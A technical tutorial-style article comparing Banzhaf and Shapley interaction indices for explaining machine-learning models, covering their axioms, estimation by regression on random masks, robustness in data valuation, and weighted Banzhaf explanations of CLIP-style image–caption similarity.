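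Because of the discount, the pair scores should be positive. Tsai and colleagues write that only the two Banzhaf indices capture this, but their table also gives Faith-Shap a positive score. As before, the indices disagree because they weight group sizes differently. A pair's joint effect is −4.20 with nobody else present, because two members earn 1.80 together while each would earn 3 alone. The effect is +2.62 with one other person present, and small and positive with more. Shapley-Taylor and the Shapley interaction index put enough weight on the first case to make the whole score negative.

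Both games favor the Banzhaf indices because their exceptions occur among the smallest teams, which have little effect on a fit that weights all teams equally. If the first team instead earned a bonus of 1 only when all eleven people took part, Faith-Banzhaf's prediction for the full team would rise by 67/2048, or about 0.03, since it fits 67 coefficients to 2,048 equally weighted payoffs. Faith-Shap's prediction would have to rise by the full 1. In feature attribution, the full team is the actual input, which is usually what the user asked about.

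### Should the scores add up to the output?

In Tsai and colleagues' view, efficiency gives a score its meaning by making it a share of a fixed total. They warn that scores can otherwise become unintuitive, and cite examples from Sundararajan and colleagues in which the sum of the Shapley interaction scores keeps growing as features are added, although v stays bounded. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) treats efficiency as the only property that matters for explanations, because it ties the scores to the quantity under study. It finds that the other axioms behind the Shapley value do little to justify explanations, and considers the choice of v more important than the choice of index. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to power indices, explains that the Banzhaf value is not efficient because its weights are fixed and ignore coalition size.

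In the three-word review from the previous section, requiring efficiency makes the fit slightly worse. At order two, Faith-Shap scores "never", "fails" and "superb" at −4/3, −7/3 and 2/3, and the three pairs at 5, 1 and 1. These add up to 4, the score of the full review. Faith-Banzhaf has the same pair scores, but each of its single-word scores is 1/6 lower. Faith-Shap is exact on the empty and full reviews and wrong by 1/3 on the other six masks, so its R² is 0.97, compared with 0.98 for Faith-Banzhaf.

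Even here, the scores can't always be read as fractions of the output. Efficiency guarantees that they add up to the total of 4, but "never fails" gets 5 and "fails" gets a negative score.

The difference can become much larger with more features. If there are 101 features and v is 1 when the mask keeps at least 51 of them and 0 otherwise, each feature has a Banzhaf value of 0.08. These values add up to 8.0, although the output only ranges from 0 to 1. With its intercept, the order-one Faith-Banzhaf explanation predicts 4.5 for the full input. The Shapley values are 1/101 each and add up to 1. But over all masks, Faith-Banzhaf has an R² of 0.64 and the Shapley values have an R² of 0.15, because they predict a gradual rise where the model's output jumps from 0 to 1. There is good reason here to reject the Banzhaf total when explaining the score of the full input, and the Shapley values when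 predicting the effect of removing features at random.

For some uses, the total doesn't matter. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, treat training examples as the features and a trained model's accuracy as v. They argue that efficiency is inessential because accuracy is not money to be paid out, and tasks such as finding bad data need only a ranking. A fixed total can even be a drawback. In an example in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026), adding random noise points to a dataset left the original points' Banzhaf values unchanged but reduced their total Shapley value by more than 25%, because part of the total went to the noise points.

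Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, object to explanations that are exact for only one input. They imagine a system that recommends 4 units of insulin for a diabetic patient with three positive test signals, A, B and C, and explains this with weights of 1, 1 and 2. Without C, those weights imply 2 units, but the system recommends 3 and now gives A and B weights of 1.5 each.

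They call an explanation method consistent if it gives the same function for every mask, and efficient if that function is exact on the mask being explained. No method can always be both and remain interpretable, because a single function that is exact on every mask is the model itself. They also quantify this conflict by proving that if we divide the masks into regions and explain each region separately, the total error plus the total disagreement between the explanations is at least the error of the best single explanation. When all masks have equal weight and the explanation may use groups of up to ℓ features, that best single explanation is Faith-Banzhaf.

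The theorem supports Faith-Banzhaf less strongly than it may seem to. Its efficiency axiom requires exactness on every input one might explain, whereas the ordinary axiom requires it only on the full and empty masks. If we keep one Faith-Shap polynomial for all masks instead of computing a new one each time, it is just as consistent as Faith-Banzhaf's.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments also gave mixed results. They fitted polynomials by regression on uniformly random masks, which approximates Faith-Banzhaf, and compared the explanations' Fourier coefficients with the model's for groups of up to three features. On film reviews, the summed squared difference was 0.54 for their order-two fit and 15.5 for Faith-Shap. On photographs, Faith-Shap did better, with 0.43 against 0.66. The measure inherently favours equal weighting, because an exact order-three Faith-Banzhaf explanation would score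 zero. Faith-Shap also did much worse on the reviews than ordinary Shapley values, which scored 1.39 without using any pairs, so poor estimates may explain part of its error there.

### The case for the plain Banzhaf interaction index

Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, accept equal weights but prefer the older index. They prove that only this index satisfies symmetry, generalized 2-efficiency, a limit condition and monotonicity. The limit condition requires the score of the group of all features to equal its Möbius coefficient. Monotonicity requires a group to score higher in one model than in another if its joint effect is at least as large for every mask of the other features and larger for at least one mask.

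They apply generalized 2-efficiency to groups of every size, whereas Faith-Banzhaf satisfies it only for groups of the largest size. A text parser, for example, may keep "isn't" whole or split it into "is" and "n't". With the Banzhaf interaction index, the scores of the two pieces always add up to the score of the whole word. They show that the Shapley interaction index can fail this test, using a model of census incomes in which education appears twice, once as a category and once as a number. For one person, the two versions had Shapley interactions of −0.068 and 0.05 with marital status. When the two were merged into one feature, its interaction with marital status should have been their sum, −0.018, but it was −0.077.

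Monotonicity also counts against Faith-Banzhaf. Let v = c·x_1x_2x_3 with c > 0. The joint effect of the first two features is c when the third is present and zero otherwise, so their Banzhaf interaction index is c/2, which grows with c. (Patel and colleagues print c, but their definition gives c/2.) At order three, Faith-Banzhaf gives the pair zero whatever c is, because it assigns the whole effect to the group of three. Someone who reads only the pair scores would miss that the first two features interact.

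Patel and colleagues' index gives the coefficients of the best-fitting polynomial only for the largest groups, although they claim this without that limit. The plain index is therefore the better choice for finding one group's average joint effect, but not for predicting an output by adding up scores.

### Noise in the value function

A separate argument for equal weights concerns errors in v. Training a neural network involves chance, so a model trained twice on the same examples can reach different accuracies. Wang and Jia ask which index best preserves the ranking of the training examples despite this randomness. They compare semivalues, the indices for single features that satisfy all the Shapley axioms except possibly efficiency. These include the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the leave-one-out score, the change in v when one example is removed from the full set.

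Their measure is the safety margin, the size of the smallest disturbance to the 2^n values of v that could reverse the order of two clearly separated examples. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of all semivalues, 2^(n/2−1) times that of leave-one-out, while the Shapley value's margin is less than n − 1 times as large as leave-one-out's. With eleven examples the factors are 22.6 and 6.6. An adversary who could make only a limited disturbance would concentrate it on the sets with the highest weights, but the Banzhaf value weights all sets equally.

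In an experiment with 20 images, five of them mislabelled, Wang and Jia computed the scores in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

By the same reasoning, if every payoff in the eleven-person game had an independent error of typical size σ, the typical error in a pair's score would be 0.09σ for the Banzhaf indices, 0.17σ for Faith-Shap, 0.30σ for the Shapley interaction index and 0.39σ for Shapley-Taylor. These differences matter most when computing v involves training a model or filling masked entries with random values, and less when v is a logit from a fixed network with fixed placeholders, which has little noise.

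Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, replied in 2023 that the Banzhaf value is not always the most robust. Wang and Jia guard against the worst possible disturbance, but real noise has a structure. Li and Yu consider weighted Banzhaf values, in which each example is present with probability w instead of 1/2, and model the noise by three numbers: a variance s_0 for an absent example, a variance s_1 for a present one, and a covariance c between the two. If c is smaller than both variances, the most robust choice is

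w = (s_0 − c) / (s_0 + s_1 − 2c).

When the variances are equal, the best w is 1/2, which gives the ordinary Banzhaf value. If c is zero and s_1 is three times s_0, larger sets are noisier, so the best w is 1/4, which puts more weight on smaller sets. No single index was the most robust in all the experiments.

Later work tested robustness to the choice of v itself. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, ranked training examples once with accuracy as v and once with the F1-score, another common measure of a classifier's quality. The two Banzhaf rankings agreed better than the two Shapley rankings on seven of eight datasets. On the Titanic passenger data, the rank correlation was 0.94 for Banzhaf and −0.19 for Shapley, but on a dataset called Pol it was 0.40 for Banzhaf and 0.67 for Shapley. Tamine and colleagues explain that,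 on the Titanic data, accuracy and F1 agree best about an example's effect in medium-sized sets, where the Banzhaf value has most of its weight. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, found a narrower advantage. Banzhaf rankings stayed stable under changes to how v treats very small sets, but were about as unstable as Shapley rankings when v was rescaled with a monotonic function or when the relative weight given to different errors changed.

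## Short movie reviews: estimating the index by regression on random masks

So far, we have computed every score from the model's outputs on all 2^n masks. That is feasible for a 15-word movie review, but for a much longer one we have to estimate the scores from a random sample of masks. We can either average the outputs or fit a regression to them, and regression is usually much more accurate.

### Averaging over random masks

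A Fourier coefficient is an average over all masks, so the average over a random sample estimates it. We draw m masks S_1, ..., S_m, tossing a fair coin for each feature, and compute

F̂(T) = (1/m) Σ_j (−1)^|S_j∩T| v(S_j).

Suppose we draw four masks of the invented review "Never fails. Superb.", which keep no words, only "never", only "fails", and the full text. The model's outputs are 0, −1, −2 and 4. For the pair "never" and "fails", the signs are +, −, − and +, so the estimate is (0 + 1 + 2 + 4)/4 = 1.75, while the true coefficient is 1.25. For "superb", the signs are +, +, + and −, so the estimate is −1.75, while the true coefficient is −0.75.

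We used the same four model calls for both groups, and could reuse them for any other group. Wang and Jia introduced this method for single features and called it maximum sample reuse. Without it, we would estimate a pair's score by averaging its discrete derivative over random masks. Each value of the derivative takes four calls, and the next pair may need new ones.

At the largest allowed order, the Faith-Banzhaf score is (−2)^|T| F(T), so any error in F̂(T) grows by a factor of 2^|T|. If q is the average of v² over all masks, the typical error of the score is

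2^|T| √((q − F(T)²)/m),

which is at most 2^|T| times the root-mean-square of v, divided by √m. This is a special case of the variance formula that Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, prove for a wide class of interaction indices. For a group of three, a root-mean-square of 1 and a target error of 0.1, we need 8/√m = 0.1, or 6,400 calls. Each further feature in the group quadruples the number, so a group of five needs 102,400.

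Even with 6,400 calls, some scores are unreliable. A 15-word review has 455 groups of three words. With a typical error of 0.1, the largest error among them would be roughly 0.3, so a group with no joint effect could appear to have a noticeable one.

The number of features n does not appear in the formula. For the Shapley interaction index, however, Thies and colleagues show that if we draw masks so that every size is equally likely, the bound on the variance grows like n^(|T|−1) for groups of two or more features. Drawing each mask in proportion to its weight in the index would avoid this growth, but that weight depends on the group we are scoring. The Banzhaf index weights all masks equally for every group, so we can use one set of uniformly drawn masks to score them all.

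Scores below the largest order are harder to estimate because each is a sum of several Fourier coefficients. In a 15-word review at order two, a single word's score combines 15 coefficients, the word's own and those of the 14 pairs that contain it. If v² is about 1 on every mask, the typical error is up to 4/√m for a pair and up to about 7.7/√m for a single word.

### Why fitting is more accurate

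Another weakness of averaging is that its error depends on the size of v, even if most of that size has nothing to do with the group. For the pair "never" and "fails", whose true score is 5, the typical error with 100 draws is 0.48. If we add 10 to every output, the true score is still 5, but the typical error rises to 4.1. This example has only eight masks, so we could evaluate them all instead of sampling, but the same arithmetic applies to long inputs.

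To see where this error comes from, write v as its Fourier sum inside the estimate:

F̂(T) = F(T) + Σ_{U≠T} F(U) c(T, U).

Here c(T, U) is the average, over the masks we drew, of the parity of T times the parity of U. Over all masks this average is zero. Over m random masks it is typically about 1/√m in size, so the estimate includes a small multiple of every other coefficient. The added 10 is part of the empty group's coefficient, so it adds error to the estimates for all the other groups.

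We could subtract the average output before estimating the other coefficients, which would remove most of that leak. Regression extends this idea to every group in the explanation. We build a matrix with one row for each mask we drew and one column for each group of at most ℓ features. An entry is 1 if the mask keeps the whole group and 0 otherwise. At order two, the mask that keeps "never" and "fails" has a 1 in the columns for the empty group, "never", "fails" and the pair of the two, and a 0 in the other three. We then look for the scores that minimise

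Σ_j (v(S_j) − Σ_{T⊆S_j, |T|≤ℓ} E_T)².

This is the definition of the Faith-Banzhaf index with the random sample in place of all the masks.

Because least squares estimates all the coefficients together, groups in the explanation no longer leak into one another. Only the groups that are too large for the explanation still do. If the sample has many more masks than coefficients, the typical error of a top-order score is therefore about

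2^|T| √(r/m),

where r is the mean squared error of the best order-ℓ polynomial. In the invented review, r is 0.0625 at order two, so with 100 draws the error for "never" and "fails" is 0.10 instead of 0.48. Adding 10 to every output changes nothing, because the intercept absorbs it. And if v has no interactions above order ℓ and no noise, the regression is exact as soon as the masks determine the coefficients, whereas averaging still leaves an error.

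The formula requires many more masks than coefficients, and an order-three explanation of a 15-word review has 576 coefficients. If such an explanation leaves a mean squared error of 0.1, the formula gives 640 calls for a typical error of 0.1, a tenth of what averaging needs. But 640 random masks would barely determine 576 coefficients, so the number of calls actually needed is well above 640.

### Penalties, and why the basis matters

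When masks are scarce, the regression usually includes a penalty on large coefficients. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients to the squared error, which shrinks all the coefficients. LASSO uses the sum of their absolute values instead, which also sets many of them to exactly zero. LASSO can work with fewer masks than coefficients if only a few coefficients matter. Both methods reduce sampling error but introduce some bias.

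Without a penalty, least squares finds the same polynomial whether the columns contain products (0 or 1) or parities (+1 or −1), because both sets of columns can express the same polynomials. We can convert the coefficients afterwards. With a penalty, the two versions give different answers, because the same function can have a small penalty in one basis and a large one in the other.

A function that equals +1 when two words are both present or both absent, and −1 otherwise, is a single parity with a coefficient of 1 in the Fourier basis. In the Möbius basis, which uses products, it is 1 − 2x_1 − 2x_2 + 4x_1x_2. Leaving out the intercept, the LASSO penalty is proportional to 1 in the Fourier basis and 8 in the Möbius basis. For the parity of three words, the figures are 1 and 26. LASSO on products therefore tends to shrink such functions heavily even when the data support them. By contrast,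 the AND of two words is a single product but needs three parities besides the constant.

The two kinds of columns also differ in how correlated they are. Over all masks, the column for "never" has a correlation of 0.58 with the column for the pair "never" and "fails", since the pair can only be present when "never" is. With few masks, this makes the effects of the two columns hard to separate. Parity columns are uncorrelated over all masks and only slightly correlated in a large sample.

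In an appendix to *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues report that LASSO on parities typically predicts the model's outputs better than the usual regressions on products, which they attribute to the properties of the Fourier transform. They give no separate figures for the comparison. Their Faith-Banzhaf baseline also used ridge regression, so some of the advantage may come from the LASSO penalty rather than from using parities. Still, switching to LASSO on parities requires no extra model calls, and the fitted coefficients convert directly into Faith-Banzhaf scores.

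### How quickly the coefficients multiply

Either basis needs one column for every group of at most ℓ features:

| Features | Largest order | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 121 |
| 60 | 2 | 1,831 |
| 60 | 3 | 36,051 |
| 100 | 5 | about 79 million |

For a 15-word review at order two, the regression is trivial to compute. With 60 words and order three, least squares without a penalty needs at least 36,051 model calls, and the matrix then has 1.3 billion entries, or about 10 gigabytes in double precision. The computation needed to solve the regression grows with the number of masks times the square of the number of coefficients.

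LASSO reduces the number of model calls, but the matrix still needs a column for every group of features up to the chosen order. With 100 features and order five, even 10,000 masks would produce a matrix of nearly 800 billion entries. Kang and colleagues recommend solving the LASSO directly when the input is short and the interactions involve few features. For longer inputs, a method has to find the important groups without listing all the others.

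### The BERT and bank experiments

Tsai and colleagues tested regression on inputs with few enough features that they could compute the exact scores for comparison. They took the first two sentences of IMDb film reviews and chose 50 examples with 15 words each. The model was a BERT classifier with 82% accuracy, and v was its predicted probability that the review was favourable. Masking a word meant deleting it. Their other dataset described customers of a Portuguese bank by 17 features, and the model was a set of decision trees with 90.5% accuracy. To compute the exact scores, they ran the models on every mask, 32,768 for a review and 131,072 for a customer.

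They estimated Faith-Shap by LASSO on products. For the Shapley-Taylor and Shapley interaction indices they used permutation sampling, which puts the features in random order and computes a pair's discrete derivative on the features that come before it. The table gives the number of model calls at which the squared error, averaged over all pairs, fell below 0.001:

| Index and method | Reviews, 15 words | Bank data, 17 features |
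|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap, regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor, permutations | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction, permutations | 3,960 | 10,422 |

Regression needed 2.7% of the masks for the reviews and 0.7% for the bank data. Permutation sampling needs many model calls for each random order. Updating every Shapley-Taylor pair for one order of 15 words takes about a hundred calls, so 2,781 calls cover only about 25 orders.

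The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regression, because each method estimated a different index. An error of 0.001 is also a stricter target for an index with larger scores. Tsai and colleagues compared only the scores for pairs of words, not those for single words.

None of the figures are for Faith-Banzhaf, but the method needs only two changes to estimate it, and the columns stay the same. The masks come from fair coin tosses instead of a distribution that favours very small and very large sets, and the fit no longer has to be exact on the empty and full reviews. The call counts don't apply to Faith-Banzhaf, because they depend on the mask weights and on how well a pairwise fit matches the model's output under those weights.

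The error formulas give a rough estimate of the number of calls needed. If the average of v² for a review is 0.3, averaging would need about 16 × 0.3/0.001 = 4,800 calls to reach the same accuracy for pairs. If an order-two fit leaves a mean squared error of 0.01, regression would need about 160 calls, plus enough to determine the 121 coefficients comfortably, so a few hundred in all.

Tsai and colleagues also used the method to explain individual reviews, with 4,000 masks for each. One review begins "I have Never forgot this movie" and says the film has stayed with the writer for years. BERT gave it a 99% probability of being favourable. At order two, "forgot" has a Faith-Shap score of −0.254 and "Never" has −0.163, but the pair has +0.818, by far the largest score in the review. Keeping both words therefore raises the predicted probability by 0.40, although each word alone lowers it. The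 pair's Faith-Banzhaf score would average the same joint effects but give more weight to masks that keep about half the words. It would probably be positive too, but we can't infer its size from the Faith-Shap score.

Scores like these deserve some caution, because the paper gives two different scores for each of four pairs. For "only good", in a review of a film with one redeeming feature, it gives −0.375 in one table and −0.243 in another, without explaining the difference. The signs agree for all four pairs.

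### From separate methods to general ones

Until 2023, each interaction index had its own estimator. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, replaced them with one method for every index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. They rewrote the weighted sum of discrete derivatives as a weighted sum of the outputs themselves:

I(S) = Σ_T (−1)^(|S|−|T∩S|) w(|T| − |T∩S|) [v(T) − v(∅)],

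where w is the weight that the index gives to a discrete derivative. The output on a mask T now appears in the score of every group S, so one model call updates all the scores. For the Banzhaf interaction index w is constant, and with uniform masks the method reduces to the Fourier average above, apart from the subtraction of v(∅). Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the estimates are correct on average and that the chance of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(mε²), where σ² is the variance of a single draw.

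SHAP-IQ is an averaging method, so its variance grows with the square of v, and for this reason Thies and colleagues call it fast but inaccurate. Two successors appeared in 2024. SVARM-IQ sorts the masks into strata and averages within each one. KernelSHAP-IQ uses regression to estimate the Shapley interaction index. Thies and colleagues describe it as accurate but slow, and say it needs an impractical number of samples when there are many higher-order terms. The software package shapiq collects these estimators, and Kang and colleagues used it for their Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor baselines.

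### What theory guarantees

For single features, regression provably needs only slightly more calls than there are features. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) fits a weighted sum of variables that equal +1/2 for a kept feature and −1/2 for a masked one. Over all masks, the best weights are exactly the Banzhaf values. Hammer and Holzman essentially showed this in 1992 with their degree-one solution, but the guarantee for a random sample of masks was new. For n features and a fixed chance of failure, on the order of n log n + n/ε calls are enough to keep the squared prediction error to at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible.

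The proof uses leverage, a measure of how strongly one row can influence a regression. Sampling rows in proportion to their leverage is a standard way to guarantee a good fit. In this regression all 2^n rows have the same leverage, so drawing masks uniformly samples the rows in proportion to their leverage.

Liu and colleagues state the result only for single features, but the reasoning extends to Faith-Banzhaf at any order. With parity columns, every entry is +1 or −1 and the columns are orthogonal, so the leverages are again equal. The same theorem then requires about p log p + p/ε calls for p coefficients. If the best order-two explanation has an R² of 0.90, a fit with ε = 0.1 has an R² of at least 0.89. This guarantee is only about faithfulness, so an individual score can still be poor.

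The bound on the relative squared error of the Banzhaf values themselves is εγ, where γ is the ratio of what the fit leaves unexplained to what it explains. Liu and colleagues say γ is typically small but report a median of around 100, which makes the bound weak. γ is this large partly because their regression has no intercept, so the average output counts as unexplained.

In practice the errors were much smaller. Liu and colleagues compared three methods on eight datasets with 8 to 241 features, using 20 calls per feature. The median relative squared error was at most 0.0012 for regression, 0.002 to 0.017 for separate sampling for each feature, and 0.037 to 0.055 for maximum sample reuse. Reuse was the least accurate, even though it uses every call in every feature's estimate, because it averages whole outputs, while separate sampling averages the much smaller differences between them.

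Liu and colleagues also improved the accuracy by drawing masks in pairs, each with its complement, which keeps exactly the features that the first mask drops. They give no theoretical reason, but the parities may explain the improvement. The complement reverses the parity of every odd-sized group and preserves that of every even-sized group, so the leaks between odd and even groups cancel exactly within each pair. Single-feature estimates therefore no longer pick up anything from the average output or from two-feature interactions. However, the leaks from groups of three, five and so on double in variance, because there are only half as many independent draws.

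A later method, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025), first fits a model to the outputs and computes that model's scores exactly. According to Thies and colleagues, it then applies maximum sample reuse to the part of v that the model misses, which is smaller than v and so causes less error. For a Faith-Banzhaf regression without a penalty, this correction changes nothing if it reuses the same uniform masks, because least squares leaves residuals whose average product with every fitted parity is already zero. The correction can help only if the fit has a penalty, the correction uses new masks, or the fitted model is of a different kind, such as decision trees.

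## Images and captions: changing how much of the input is masked

Drawing masks by fair coin tosses has a drawback on long inputs, because nearly all the masks keep about half the features. With 100 features, about 96% of masks keep between 40 and 60, and fewer than one in a million keep 75 or more. At this length, the Faith-Banzhaf index therefore describes how the model behaves when about half the text or picture is missing.

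Such inputs are rare in training, so the model's outputs on them may reveal little about how it handles real ones. The explanation can also fit the model well on these masks but be inaccurate near the actual input. In the earlier example where v is 1 if the mask keeps at least 51 of 101 features, the order-one explanation had an R² of 0.64 but predicted 4.5 for the full input, where v is 1.

We can instead keep each feature with a probability p other than 1/2, as Li and Yu did with training examples. A mask S then has the weight p^|S| (1 − p)^(n−|S|). With p = 0.9 and 100 features, the masks keep 90 features on average, with a standard deviation of 3. In the 101-feature example, v is 1 on practically every such mask, so the explanation correctly predicts 1 for the full input and gives every feature a score near zero. These scores are accurate, since removing ten features at random doesn't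 change the output, but they don't show that the output depends on whether a majority of the features are kept.

### The best polynomial when p is not 1/2

The proof for equal weights used the orthogonality of parity functions, which fails for other values of p. Products of the variables x_j − p can replace the parity functions. Each variable x_j − p has an average of zero, because x_j equals 1 with probability p. If T and U are different groups, some feature i belongs to only one of them. The features are independent, so the average of the product Π_{j∈T} (x_j − p) · Π_{j∈U} (x_j − p) has the average of x_i − p as a factor and is therefore zero.

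To write v in these products, replace each x_i in the Möbius expansion by p + (x_i − p) and multiply out. The coefficient of the product for T is

I_p(T) = Σ_{R⊇T} p^(|R|−|T|) a(R).

This is the weighted Banzhaf interaction index, the average of the discrete derivative Δ_T v when every other feature is present with probability p. Since the products are orthogonal, the best polynomial of degree ℓ again keeps the terms for groups of up to ℓ features and drops the rest:

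g(x) = Σ_{|T|≤ℓ} I_p(T) Π_{i∈T} (x_i − p).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in Π_{i∈S} x_i gives the weighted Faith-Banzhaf scores:

E_S = Σ_{T⊇S, |T|≤ℓ} (−p)^(|T|−|S|) I_p(T).

At p = 1/2, this is the earlier formula for the unweighted index. The variable x_i − 1/2 is −1/2 times the parity function of feature i, so g is the cut-off Fourier sum with rescaled coefficients.

The invented review "Never fails. Superb." shows what a larger p does:

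| | ℓ = 1, p = 0.5 | ℓ = 1, p = 0.9 | ℓ = 2, p = 0.5 | ℓ = 2, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intercept | −1.5 | −6.16 | 0.25 | 1.46 |
| never | 1.5 | 4.22 | −1.5 | −2.62 |
| fails | 0.5 | 3.22 | −2.5 | −3.62 |
| superb | 1.5 | 2.62 | 0.5 | −0.62 |
| never, fails | | | 5 | 5.8 |
| never, superb | | | 1 | 1.8 |
| fails, superb | | | 1 | 1.8 |
| Prediction, full review (true value 4) | 2 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 4.00 |
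| Prediction, no words (true value 0) | −1.5 | −6.16 | 0.25 | 1.46 |
| R² under the same p | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.999 |

With p = 0.9, even the order-one explanation nearly matches the output for the full review, but it is far off for the empty one. The order-two explanation gives "superb" a score of −0.62, although the word alone raises the output by 1. Masks without the other two words have only 1% of the weight, so the fit there is an extrapolation. For large p, the average effect I_p is safer to read. For a single word, it equals the word's score plus p times the sum of the scores of its pairs. For "superb", this is −0.62 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 2.62.

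### What holds for every p, and what fails

Marichal and Mathonet studied a more general form of this family, in which each feature has its own probability p_i. They proved that the weighted index keeps most of the useful properties of the ordinary one. For example, if v is a sum of two functions of separate sets of features, a group that includes features from both sets has zero interaction. The index treats all features alike only if all the probabilities are equal.

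Their example is a majority vote of three features, where v is 1 if the mask keeps at least two of them. The interaction between two of the features is then 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that the mask keeps the third. At p = 1/2 this is zero, which suggests that the two features don't interact. At p = 0.9 it is −0.8, because the third feature is usually kept, and then either of the other two is enough for a majority. At p = 0.1 it is +0.8, because the third is usually masked, and then a majority requires both of the others. A score from this family is therefore hard to interpret without knowing p.

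Marichal and Mathonet also showed how to recover the older indices from the weighted index. The limit p = 0 gives the Möbius coefficients. Averaging over p from 0 to 1, with the same p for every feature, gives the Shapley interaction index. If each feature's probability varies independently, the average is the ordinary Banzhaf interaction index.

Generalized 2-efficiency fails when p is not 1/2 and there are three or more features. Tsai and colleagues' results imply that linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom hold for every p, and their uniqueness theorem shows that all four axioms can hold together only at p = 1/2. For example, if v = x_1x_2, the two features have an effect of 1 when merged into one, but their separate average effects are p each, which add up to 2p. In the review, at p = 0.9, "never" and "fails" have order-one scores that add up to 7.44, but they score 2.8 as a single unit.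 Splitting a phrase into words, or a word into smaller tokens, can therefore inflate its total score considerably.

For images, Tsai and colleagues nevertheless suggest giving more weight to masks that keep more features. In their example, the full image has ten times the weight of a mask that drops one feature, and that mask has nine times the weight of one that drops two. If each feature were kept independently with probability p = 10/11, both ratios would be ten.

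### Matching a picture to its caption

*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies the weighted index, in a method called FIxLIP, to models that measure how well a caption fits a picture. The models are OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP and SigLIP-2. Each has one encoder that turns the picture into a vector and another that does the same for the caption. The output is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, multiplied by a constant of about 100. The features are the patches of the picture, 49 in the smallest CLIP model, and the tokens of the caption, which are words or pieces of words. After the features outside S are masked, v(S) is the similarity between what remains of the picture and what remains of the caption.

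Single-feature scores are particularly unsuitable here. The word "banana" should raise the similarity if the picture shows a banana and lower it otherwise, so its effect depends on which patches are present. If the encoders added up one vector per feature and the vectors' lengths were fixed, the only interactions in the similarity would be between one word and one patch. Real encoders also combine words with words and patches with patches, so FIxLIP scores all three kinds of pairs as well as single features.

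In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest interaction is between the caption token "doll" and an image patch showing the printed word "dollar". The model scores the caption as a good match partly because of this similar spelling. A heatmap of single scores could highlight both the token and the patch, but it couldn't show that they interact. In another picture, a patch showing the letter T and part of an O interacts strongly both with another patch of the same sign and with the caption word "town". Baniecki and colleagues suspect that all three interact, which an order-two explanation cannot represent because it covers only single features and pairs.

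### Two million values from a few thousand encodings

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features. A picture with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs. For such inputs, Baniecki and colleagues either estimate single-feature scores first and then fit only the 2,556 pairs among the 72 highest-scoring features, or fit only the 5,880 pairs that combine a token with a patch.

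They save computation by using the fact that the two encoders run separately. They draw separate masks for the picture and the caption, encode each masked version once, and compute the similarity of every masked picture with every masked caption. They then fit the order-two polynomial by least squares. For 49 patches and a 12-token caption, their rule for dividing a budget of 2^21 values gives about 5,900 masked pictures and 355 masked captions, so roughly 6,300 encodings yield 2.1 million values of v.

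These values are not independent, because each masked caption appears in thousands of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimate of an explanation's squared error is correct on average, but its variance may be much larger than with 2.1 million independent values. In the worst case, their bound on the variance is only as good as the bound for about 335 independent values. The method made the model computations more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster. Later, Thies and colleagues used decision trees to explain a SigLIP-2 output from only 2,048 model calls.

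The shortcut works because the weight of a mask under p is the weight of its picture part times the weight of its caption part. It is unknown whether the Shapley weights can be split this way. Baniecki and colleagues therefore compared the two versions of FIxLIP at roughly equal running time, which meant giving the Shapley version fewer values, only 2^17 (about 131,000).

### Does a larger p give better explanations?

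Baniecki and colleagues tried p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. In one test, they used the explanation to choose the masks with the highest and lowest predicted similarity for each number of features. If the explanation is good, the model's actual similarities for these two masks should be far apart. On 1,000 pictures with captions, FIxLIP did better than two heatmap methods, GAME and Grad-ECLIP. Setting p = 0.7 worked best when the masks removed less than half the input, and p = 0.3 worked best when they removed more. This agrees with the objection to equal weights. However, all the pairs came from those that CLIP rated most similar, so the result may not extend to poor matches.

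Another test measured how well each explanation ranked the similarities under random masks. Each value of p gave the best results on masks drawn with that p. But explanations fitted at 0.7 predicted sparse masks much better than explanations fitted at 0.3 predicted fuller ones, so the larger value is preferable if the user doesn't know which masks will matter. The Shapley version did well on average, as might be expected, since it spreads its weight over many mask sizes.

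The third test was a pointing game. Baniecki and colleagues combined four photographs into one picture and wrote captions naming one to four of the objects, such as a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball. The interaction between "banana" and a patch should be positive in the banana photograph and negative elsewhere. The score is the share of the total interaction strength that has the right sign:

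| Method | 49 patches, one object | 49 patches, four objects | 196 patches, four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| exCLIP | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
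| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

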